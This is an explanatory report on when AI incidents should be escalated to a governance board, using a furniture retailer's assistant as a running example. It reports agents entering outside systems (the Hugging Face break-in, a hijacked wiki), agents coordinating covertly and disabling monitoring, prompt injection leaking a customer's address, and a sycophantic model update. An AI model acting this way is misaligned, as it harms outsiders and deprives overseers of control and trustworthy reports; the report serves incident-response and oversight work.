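# Escalation triggers for AI incidents: harmful outputs, prompt injection, model extraction and unauthorised agent actions

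## What an AI incident is and who hears of it inside an organisation

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or an attack on the system, has caused harm or broken a rule set for it. Examples include a chatbot giving a customer someone else's address and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers or support staff usually notice an incident first, but they often lack the authority to switch the system off, tell the people affected or accept the risk of keeping it running. An escalation trigger is a written condition that, once met, requires them to pass the problem to a named higher authority within a set time. Companies have long had rules of this kind for computer break-ins, but those rules suit AI systems badly, partly because of how the systems work.

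### A customer-service agent, part by part

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders. The assistant uses a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model has no built-in record of the retailer's returns policy or of who is logged in, so the software around it gathers that material into one text, called the context. The context includes the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and perhaps a help page. The model continues this text with either an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up order 4417 or refund £60. The software carries out any request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over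 many steps by calling tools.

The retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the help page all reach the model as text in the same context, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow only the retailer's instructions. The tools often run on the agent's login. If that login opens the whole order database, a customer who persuades the agent to look up orders effectively has the same access.

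The remaining part is the log. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper by consultants at Deloitte Italy, says it should record at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the searches of stored documents and the identity of the user behind each exchange. Without the log, nobody can establish when an event began or how far it spread. Rerunning the system is a poor substitute because the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. The log can also contain personal details that customers type into chat windows, so the paper recommends that companies guard it as a sensitive archive and delete it on a schedule.

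Our retailer almost certainly rents access to the model from a provider, the organisation that develops an AI model or system, rather than having trained it. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model or system to use. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project at the standards body OASIS, divides responsibilities between the two in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which calls deployers "consumers". Providers are responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training and the servers it runs on. Deployers are responsible for the prompts and context, the filters in their own application and the detection of incidents.

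Giving detection to the deployer makes sense here because the retailer can check which customer placed order 4418, while the provider usually has only the text that passed through its servers. But only the provider can retrain the model or notice the same trick at fifty other shops. Under the framework, contracts should therefore settle in advance who does what in an incident. A laboratory that runs its own agents on its own machines is both provider and deployer, so there may be no outside customer to notice a problem.

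### From alert to incident

Suppose a customer claims in a message to be the delivery manager and says he needs the address on order 4418, which belongs to someone else. The agent calls the lookup tool.

A monitor flags that one customer's session has requested another customer's order. This is an alert, a signal that something may be wrong. The cause could be an attack, a mistyped number or a couple sharing an account. If the database refuses the request, the retailer has had a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or did no harm. If the database returns the record and the agent reads out the address, it is an incident. Someone then assigns it a severity level, usually one of four, which determines how quickly it is escalated and to what level of seniority. Reading out one address to a curious neighbour might get the lowest level, while a script that does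 the same across 40,000 orders might get the highest. The number of records is a poor guide on its own, because reading out one address to a violent former partner is also very serious.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own definition is broader than the one used here because it includes near misses. They also name two earlier stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as an agent's login that gives it too much access. It becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world, here when the assistant goes live. Their broad definition is better for learning, since the blocked lookup reveals the same faulty login as the successful one. For escalation, it is probably better to keep near misses separate, because a public chatbot may block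 such attempts all day and a board that is told of every one will soon stop reading the reports.

Safety research and security research differ more widely in what they count as an incident. Wei and Heim include only safety and rights incidents and exclude those in which outsiders compromise a system, which appears to rule out the theft of a model. Meghnagi and colleagues require that someone or something has compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, or of the data and tools it can reach, through a technique specific to AI. Their definition does not obviously cover a case in which the furniture assistant, with no attacker involved, advises a customer to clean a sofa with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas.

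The Coalition for Secure AI uses a broader list of incidents, which includes declining accuracy, bias, theft, misuse, harmful output from harmless prompts, and agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain because the user said "thanks". A company that takes its definition from only one of these traditions leaves a class of events out of its escalation rules.

### Why ordinary alarms miss these events

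Any sizeable company has people who watch for intrusions, using tools that look for malicious software, stolen passwords, odd connections and bursts of failed requests. Those tools would find nothing wrong in the address incident, because the fault lay in what the sentences meant, which the tools do not examine. The customer logged in with his own password and installed nothing. The agent used its own valid login, the database found and returned the record, and the web server sent code 200, the standard signal for a successful request. As Meghnagi and colleagues point out, this looks like any other call to the service at the network level.

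Searching for known attack phrases helps only a little, because an attacker can always reword the request. The consultants would keep rules for those phrases but add two other kinds of detection. One uses classifiers that judge the intent of a message whatever its wording. The other looks for departures from normal behaviour, such as an unusual run of tool calls, or a spike of refusals followed by a success, which suggests that somebody kept rephrasing a request until it worked. They also want a shared identifier on every step of a session, since a message, a search and a lookup can each look harmless until someone views them together. These measures are sensible, but the consultants give no detection rates, so we can't tell how much they would catch. Their example of an unprepared company is one that discovers a working attack on its assistant three weeks after the attack began.

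Reports from people fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employees, support tickets, regulators and the press alongside automated monitoring as ways the company may learn of a potential incident. For the retailer, the first alert could easily be an emailed complaint from the customer whose address was disclosed.

Still, some AI incidents produce plenty of conventional warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring and is not neutral, those agents had already crashed an internal server on 4 July. As early as May, a team at the company had noticed that agents meant to work separately were leaving each other messages, but had not understood what it meant. A better alarm would not obviously have helped, because people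 had already seen the warning signs, and what mattered then was whom they were obliged to tell.

### The ladder

Job titles vary, but the usual escalation route has four levels. The on-call engineer, who is on duty to answer alerts, checks whether the alert is real. If it is, an incident commander, who need not be especially senior, takes over and directs the response until it ends. Executives such as the head of security and the general counsel become involved when the response will be expensive, when the law may require a notification, or when journalists are likely to call. Above them, the governance board has the final say over the organisation's AI risks. In a small firm, one person may cover two of these levels.

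For the lower levels of escalation, the Coalition for Secure AI offers a responsibility matrix of a type common in project management. It identifies who is "responsible" for doing the work, who is "accountable" for the decision, who is "consulted" for advice and who is only "informed".

| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
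| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The third row, on taking the model offline, matters most. An engineer does this, and the incident commander owns the decision. They don't have to contact the chief executive first. Legal staff do have to be available for advice, which could delay the shutdown at night if the company treats "consulted" as "must agree". A deployer such as the retailer cannot shut down a model on its provider's servers, but it can disconnect its own assistant, or withdraw the assistant's access to the order database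 and leave the rest running.

Legal and compliance are accountable for external communication, so one person has the authority to stop the system and another decides whether to tell customers why. A company that rehearses only the shutdown will be slow to decide whether to inform customers.

The matrix has no column for executives or the board. The coalition presents it as an example for each organisation to adapt, so the omission is minor, but if an organisation copies it unaltered, escalation will end at the incident commander. Elsewhere the framework asks for leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Together, the two passages let a fairly junior person stop the system but require a senior one to approve its return, which seems right. An unnecessary stop leaves the retailer's customers without answers for an afternoon, whereas a premature restart could expose another customer's address.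 The kind of event determines how far these decision rights should extend and whether escalation should skip the lower levels.

### What a governance board is

In a deploying company, the governance board is typically either an AI governance committee of senior managers or the company board's risk or audit committee. Meghnagi and colleagues want the risk or audit committee to approve the incident playbook, and the governance board to receive regular figures on how many AI systems are in scope, how much of their activity the logs cover, and how long detection and containment take. The board would thus supervise before and after an incident rather than during one. Many companies may not yet have this oversight. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that the consultants cite, 74% of organisations expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

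A laboratory's board has greater responsibility, because its decisions cover models that thousands of deployers will build on. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, and the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could then, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

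In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the corporation. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's. UNB reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gives him "full observation rights" on the corporation's board, including access to all safety-related information. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four that can halt releases. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's AI testing centre. It described the committee's remit as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI".

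The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony with some approval, but objects that the members are part-time directors with no dedicated staff that outsiders can identify.

Power over releases does not guarantee that the committee hears about incidents, however. Releases come to it on a schedule, with a file of test results, but an incident can happen at any time, possibly in a model that is months from release, and somebody has to decide to escalate it. Under OpenAI's published framework, material revisions to the framework itself go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework names no kind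 of incident that must go to either. A separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan governs how staff assess a potential incident, grade its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", and it may well contain such a rule. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of the earlier failures of OpenAI's test environments before the break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

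Other laboratories have now promised something similar. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to run internal controls, including controls to keep its models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", to have an internal team check those controls and to bring in an outside auditor. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes whatever they find. The clause on the committee sets no deadline and does not list events that must be reported to the committee, so a company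 could comply with a quarterly report.

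## Which events go to the governance board at once

Under the White House accord, each company decides which events its board committee must hear about and how soon. It can have staff score every incident for severity and tell the board about anything above a certain score, or it can list types of event that go to the board whatever their score. Scoring takes account of the circumstances, but staff need a rough idea of the damage first. A list works in the first hour, when nobody knows the damage, though it will sometimes alert directors to incidents that turn out to be minor.

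### Scoring the damage

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes a severity matrix for grading incidents. A panel of experts wrote the guide for security staff who may know little about generative AI. Staff score an incident from 1 to 4 on up to five dimensions, including functional impact (whether the system still does its job) and data impact (whether anyone has exposed or altered the data). The highest score becomes the severity of the whole incident, where 4 is critical, 3 is high, 2 is medium and 1 is low.

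Suppose a customer persuades the furniture retailer's assistant to send him the names and addresses of 40,000 other customers. Staff have had to switch off order lookups, but the assistant otherwise works. They score the incident 2 for functional impact, 4 for data impact, and 1, 1 and 2 for the other three dimensions. OWASP's rule uses the highest score, so the incident is critical. The guide has a nearly identical example, in which data impact alone puts the incident in the top grade. Averaging the scores would give 2.0, a medium incident that could wait until morning, because the low scores would offset the high score for data impact.

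Taking the highest score has its own weakness. An incident that scores 3 on all five dimensions is rated only high, below one that scores 4 on a single dimension and 1 on the rest. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found this problem when they tested their own five-level escalation scheme on ten documented incidents. One was the many sexualised fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, and another was the psychological harm that some people suffer from talking to chatbots. In both, several kinds of harm reached level 3 and none reached level 4, although regulators treated the harm as severe. Both qualified for escalation only because the scheme lets assessors group related events and judge them as one. (The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since elsewhere it rates the images at level 4 to 5 when they are counted together.) A company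 could address this weakness in OWASP's matrix by counting three scores of 3 as a 4.

A company that runs AI agents should also group small incidents that share a root cause. If a faulty login makes the retailer's assistant read out one customer's address to a stranger each day, staff may score every case as low, and after three months ninety customers will have lost their privacy without the board knowing. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

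The severity grade then determines how quickly staff should respond. OWASP's sample deadlines for a critical incident give staff less than 15 minutes to begin containing it, less than four hours to remove the cause and less than eight to restore service. Executives are told immediately. The guide lists the board among those who need to be told quickly about a critical incident, but sets no deadline for telling it.

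The four-hour deadline looks optimistic unless the company keeps an older, verified version of the model ready, because retraining and testing a large model takes longer than that. The company must also specify when the clock starts. If it starts when somebody declares an incident, staff can spend three days deciding whether to declare one and still meet every deadline.

### Who may stop the system

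The obvious objection to sending any event to the board at once is that no board can meet within 15 minutes, and its members may be asleep. The speed of agents strengthens this objection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop that NIST, the US standards institute, ran for more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than people can respond.

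Staff can notify the board of an incident without waiting for its approval to act. Before anything happens, the board puts in writing who may stop what. During an incident, staff use that power first and then tell the board, so an agent can be stopped at 3 a.m. without a director's approval.

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in lists the main decisions as pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment, notifying the people affected and approving a restart. In the report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may make these decisions but does not yet name anyone. The allocation below is one workable answer. As in the Coalition for Secure AI's matrix, the incident commander decides whether to take a service offline and legal staff decide on outside communication, while the rest of the allocation is a synthesis.

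| Decision | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or cut off its access | On-call engineer, alone | Hears at once if an automatic trigger applies |
| Take a whole service offline or isolate a network | Incident commander | Hears at once if an automatic trigger applies, otherwise in the next regular report |
| Notify affected people and authorities | General counsel | Hears beforehand if time allows, but can't hold up a notice that the law requires |
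| Restart after an automatic trigger | Responsible executive proposes | Approves |
| Keep running with a known, serious risk | Nobody below the board | Decides |

Every row needs to name a deputy. OWASP recommends fallback contacts for people who don't answer, and if only one engineer holds a power, nobody can use it while that engineer is unreachable.

Official guidance now gives some support to making the rules for restarting stricter than those for stopping. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for laboratories that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want laboratories to have shutdown policies, to check before any restart that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and to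 resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. "Senior leaders" could mean just executives, so the table goes further than the agencies.

Permission to stop a test only helps if someone uses it. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed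 several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A harm score would probably not have helped in June, because the visible damage was slight. The problem was that the test continued by default because nobody had shown it was dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed that default. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. Since it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, up to an hour could pass before a pause, which is four times OWASP's sample limit.

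Staff will also hesitate to raise an alarm if a false one can hurt their careers. Gomez and colleagues note that aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle. An engineer who stops an expensive training run over a false alarm deserves the same protection.

### Events that need no score

Gomez and colleagues' scheme escalates an incident at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or if the developer loses control of the model. The scheme borrows from public health, which has used automatic triggers for decades. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, even if there is only one and the patient is recovering.

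They justify this with three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. A laboratory may see that its model explained how to culture a pathogen but not what the user did with the explanation. If the laboratory waits for proof of harm, people will already be in hospital when it escalates the incident.

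The scheme is meant for deciding when governments need to coordinate internationally, so its list is short. A company board should hear about more events. The list below draws on Gomez and colleagues, OWASP, the US agencies and OpenAI. None of them lists all eight items, and sending each one to the company's governance board is this report's own synthesis.

- A death, or credible and imminent danger to life.
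- Suspected loss of model weights.
- An agent's entry into a system that belongs to an outsider.
- An agent's disabling or evading its monitoring.
- Sensitive data reaching outsiders.
- An injected instruction that an agent carried out with high privileges.
- An event that may have started a legal deadline.
- An event that nobody can yet bound or stop.

**Danger to life.** An incident that endangers even one person's life goes to the board at once, whether or not the AI system caused the danger. The one-person threshold and the inclusion of dangers the system did not cause are this report's synthesis. Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and some require a great deal of it. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OWASP calls for an immediate response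 where there is a high potential for physical harm, which supports escalating on danger alone.

One of the ten test cases shows why causation is a bad filter here. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues' scheme excludes the case because the chatbot could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. That is defensible for an international scheme but wrong for the company, whose staff may be the only people who know of the danger. "Credible" should require a specific detail, such as a named victim, a method or a date, so that the trigger does not apply to every angry message. The trigger should also cover help towards a weapon of mass destruction, even if the danger is months away.

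**Model weights.** Gomez and colleagues explicitly name the theft of weights. SB 53 covers it only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which the developer will rarely see because the thief runs the model on his own machines. When a large model file leaves the network, OWASP's sample monitoring rules call only for a block on outgoing traffic and an incident ticket. The block is right, but a ticket can sit in a queue all weekend. Nobody can recall a copied file, so suspected theft has to be enough to notify the board, which goes further than the published schemes. A company that stores the weights of a model it has adapted needs this trigger, but the furniture retailer can leave it out because it rents its model.

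**Other people's systems.** The US agencies call this kind of event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines it as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised contact with outsiders is one example. OpenAI plans an escalation trigger for agents that get round a third party's security controls.

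Neither requires every such entry to go to the board regardless of damage. The reason to require it is that the outsider is the one who can measure the damage, and may not yet know that anyone has been in. Using a password left on a public web page should count as entry, but reading the page should not.

The category for unauthorised agent actions has to be defined by what the agent did, because companies can argue at length over labels. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, and OpenAI later said the episode did not amount to a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. That decision was about disclosure, but an internal trigger limited to "security incidents" would have kept the hijacking from the board for the same reason.

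**Monitoring.** An agent that switches off its monitoring removes the evidence of what it does next, so a log with no alerts doesn't show that it behaved safely. The agencies' practices include shutdown policies for both monitor outages and tampering. Gomez and colleagues find that only one of SB 53's triggers currently works without confirmed harm, the clause on deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. Both sources support stopping the agent, but whether to tell the board at once should depend on the cause. If the monitor crashed on its own, staff can pause the agent and repair the monitor without alerting the board immediately. If the agent disabled the monitor, edited its own logs or found a way round the monitoring, staff should tell the board at once, even when nothing else looks wrong.

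**Sensitive data.** This trigger is the most likely to overwhelm a board with reports if the company words it loosely. OWASP's example makes an incident critical on data impact alone, but the retailer would not want to call a director because a couple who share an account saw each other's orders. DORA uses numerical thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected. These are easy to test but miss the most serious small cases, such as a violent former partner obtaining one person's address.

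The kind of data exposed matters as much as the quantity. Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let a program act as the account's owner. Gomez and colleagues score the realised harm at 2 to 3 out of 5, and their scheme returns an "alert", one step below full escalation. A company board should hear of such a case immediately, because anyone else who found the tokens could have used them. A better trigger would cover the exposure of any quantity of passwords, access tokens, health records or details of people known to be at risk, and would use a threshold like DORA's 10% of users for ordinary customer data. This combined trigger is this report's own synthesis.

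**Injected instructions.** Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It goes to the board at once when an agent has obeyed such an instruction while its login let it move money, delete records, change other people's access or run code on live systems, because the attacker can use those powers for as long as the injection works. Repeated attempts alone do not need to go to the board. OWASP's sample rule sensibly has the system suspend the access key and notify the on-call engineer if one internet address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes.

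None of the published schemes treats an agent action prompted by an attacker as an automatic trigger, so this item is almost entirely a synthesis. The US agencies' definition excludes such actions because it counts them as instructed. That makes sense for research into why agents go astray on their own, but a company that copied the definition into its escalation rules would miss the attacks that deployers most need to catch.

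**Legal deadlines.** The board should be told at once when an incident starts a legal reporting deadline, because a company that misses one has accepted a legal risk, and accepting serious risks is the board's job. OpenAI's governance framework has staff check each incident for reporting duties, and OWASP tells companies to know theirs, but neither says to notify the board when a deadline starts. Lawyers, not engineers, should decide whether an incident has started one. The EU AI Act, for instance, counts some infringements of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, and Gomez and colleagues object that nobody has translated this into signs a developer could look for in its data.

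A company can't rely on statutory reporting deadlines alone to decide when to alert its board. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, concludes that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the laws in California, Illinois and New York, so if OpenAI had waited for a statutory deadline, its board might never have been alerted.

**Events without a known limit.** Responders often can't say how far an incident has spread, so they can't score it on the severity matrix. OWASP tells them to establish the "blast radius" first, meaning every model, dataset, application and decision that the incident has touched. Gomez and colleagues ask whether anyone can contain the event, and then whether people can regain control, repair the systems and undo the effects on society. Both treat these as assessment questions, to which this report adds time limits.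 Responders should notify the board if nobody has found a way to begin containment after 15 minutes, or if nobody can say who is affected after an hour. For the same reason, a responder who doesn't know the data impact should enter a 4 and lower it later.

### How much suspicion is enough

Several of these triggers apply to suspected events, and staff will want to know how strong the suspicion has to be. A short calculation gives a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the event is a grave incident, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss if the incident is grave and the board hears of it late. Keeping quiet costs *p* × *L* on average, and escalating costs about *C*. So staff should escalate when

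*p* × *L* > *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs $20,000 (*C*) in lawyers' time, lost sleep and a paused service, and that telling the board late about a grave incident costs $2 million (*L*). The threshold for escalating an event is then a 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%, chance that it is grave. (The exact threshold is *C* / (*C* + *L*), or 0.99%, because escalating a grave incident isn't a false alarm, but the difference is too small to matter here.) As a check, take 100 events that each have a 1% chance of being grave. Escalating all of them costs about $2 million, and so does missing the one grave incident expected among them.

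This threshold is much lower than most people would set by instinct. An engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless has a 5% suspicion, five times the threshold, and should escalate. The figures can be rough. If *L* is wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the threshold is between 0.2% and 5%, and a 30% suspicion is still well above it.

*L* is only the loss from delay, however, so the threshold depends on whether staff can stop the event. If the on-call engineer has already cut off the agent's access, telling the board late might cost only $100,000, and the threshold rises to 20%. Staff then have time to find out more before they call anyone. If they can't contain the event, the threshold stays at 1%, which is why it makes sense to escalate anything that nobody can bound or stop.

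The company also has to include other people's losses in *L*. In the July break-in, agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high and fail to escalate incidents that hurt outsiders.

Setting an automatic trigger means doing this calculation in advance. For stolen model weights, the loss from delay is so large that any realistic suspicion would justify telling the board at once, and an engineer shouldn't have to estimate that loss at 3 a.m.

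### Keeping the alarms worth answering

At a threshold of 1%, 99 out of 100 of the weakest alarms that reach the board will be false. People stop paying attention after enough false alarms, and a director who has had forty pointless calls may not answer the next one. Later false alarms therefore do more harm than earlier ones, but the calculation gives them all the same weight.

The board's workload would depend on the company. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of those actions reached an outside party, or about one a month for each company, which a board committee could easily handle. The figure is rough. The co-founder, whose company sells security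 services, can count only incidents that have come to light and believes the total is above 80. Even three times as many cases would be manageable.

For a deployer with a million customers, some kinds of harm happen all the time at a low level. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which always lose some money to fraud. Banks compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. A retailer could track complaints about wrong advice in the same way and tell the board when the monthly rate doubles. The method needs agreed categories and plenty of data, which few companies have yet for AI incidents, so for now most will have to guess the baseline.

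The company should also review each trigger regularly, recording how many alarms it produced, how many were serious, what resources the false alarms used, and which serious incidents the trigger missed, whether they reached the board another way or not at all. The missed incidents are the hardest to identify but the most useful to record, since a trigger that never produces false alarms may be too narrow.

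A company needs a long record of false alarms before it can justify dropping a trigger. If a trigger has produced *n* false alarms and no real one, a standard statistical rule says the true share of real ones could still be as high as about 3 / *n*. To be reasonably sure that this share is below 1%, the company needs some 300 false alarms in a row, which would take 25 years at one a month. So a quiet year or a run of false alarms is a reason to tighten the trigger's wording or make each alarm quicker to handle, for example by sending a two-line message to one director on duty instead of convening the whole committee.

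### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has described its escalation procedure in more detail than most companies, mainly because of the break-in. The OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework contains no severity levels, escalation deadlines or names of the people who decide, and it leaves the details to the internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that hacks its way out of a test could fall under either plan.

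According to the August 2026 report, agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual safety or security categories, and recognising this may take specialists from several teams. OpenAI is therefore adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with a model's intended goals or limits) to its AI safety plan. The protocol will include "severity-based escalation triggers" for behaviours such as attempting to get round a boundary, coordinating without authorisation between agents or separate runs, and getting round a third party's security controls. It will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each severity level requires.

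OpenAI calls these triggers severity-based, but the type of event sets them off, as with an automatic trigger, and severity determines the response. This is a sound design. The triggers cover attempts, so they would have covered an agent that tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server on 8 May, two months before the break-in. They also cover coordination between agents, the sign whose importance OpenAI's leaders missed. But OpenAI also says cheating on tasks is a common problem in training and tests, so attempts to get round boundaries may be frequent. Whether the right ones reach senior people will depend on the severity levels, and OpenAI was still developing the framework for those in August.

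OpenAI also expects its monitoring to find such events sooner. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed that claim, and an early warning helps only if the person who receives it stops the test.

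Further up, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to company leadership. The August report gives no severity level at which this group or the Safety and Security Committee must be told of a new incident.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for publishing cases, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case, and investigators then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including any that may require warning a third party, have no fixed timetable. A case as serious as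 the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count as complex and so have no deadline.

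## Harmful outputs: when one bad answer is enough

OpenAI's new triggers concern agents that take actions, but a chatbot that only produces text or pictures can also cause an incident. It may give dangerous instructions, make a humiliating picture, or reply harmlessly to someone who is planning to hurt people. Many companies would notice such problems by counting complaints, which works for some problems and fails badly for others.

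The table separates four cases, with examples based on the furniture retailer's assistant. The division and the triggers are a synthesis, not a published scheme.

| Case | Example | Escalate when |
|---|---|---|
| A single grave answer | The assistant recommends cleaning a sofa with bleach and ammonia | There is one credible report |
| A mild fault at scale | It agrees with any customer who thinks a tall bookcase needn't be fixed to the wall | The estimated number of people harmed passes a set limit |
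| A fault confined to one group | Its safety advice is wrong only in Polish | One group's error rate is several times everyone else's |
| Danger from the user | A customer describes plans to hurt a former partner | A trained reviewer thinks the danger may be real |

### A single grave answer

A user who asks for a recipe for poison and gets one has no reason to complain. The customer who mixed bleach and ammonia might complain, but only after being injured. Even if everyone harmed did complain, staff would have one complaint, too few to trigger a rule based on volume. The trigger therefore has to depend on the content of the answer.

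When a report comes in, an engineer will usually type the same question into the system to see whether the answer comes back, but often it doesn't. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so one unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the answer. The answer may also differ because the customer had been chatting for an hour beforehand or the provider has since updated the model. In its advice to security teams on AI incidents, Microsoft traces a harmful answer to a probability distribution, whereas a fault in ordinary software would trace to a line of code.

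Suppose the harmful answer appears with probability *p* each time. One replay misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent replays all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer needs that figure to fall to 0.05, which takes

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) replays.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once, an engineer needs at least 59 replays if it appears 5% of the time, 299 if it appears 1% of the time and 2,995 if it appears 0.1% of the time. An engineer who tries ten times will miss a 5% answer about 60% of the time.

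A few failed replays are therefore very weak evidence that the customer invented the answer. The log is much better evidence. If 299 replays all come back clean, the engineer can be reasonably confident that the answer appears less than 1% of the time under the conditions tested. On a service with a million similar conversations a month, that still allows for nearly 10,000 harmful answers. An engineer who leaves out the earlier conversation or tests a newer model is measuring a different *p*, which could be zero.

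Staff should escalate based on the log or a believable screenshot, and run the replays at the same time. The replays can still help estimate how many other people may have received the same answer, and check whether a fix works.

### A mild fault at scale

Nobody would wake a director because a chatbot had flattered one customer. But on 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the effects, which went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one user in 100,000 to do something harmful, such as abandoning a medicine, that would have been 5,000 people in a week. (The rate is invented.)

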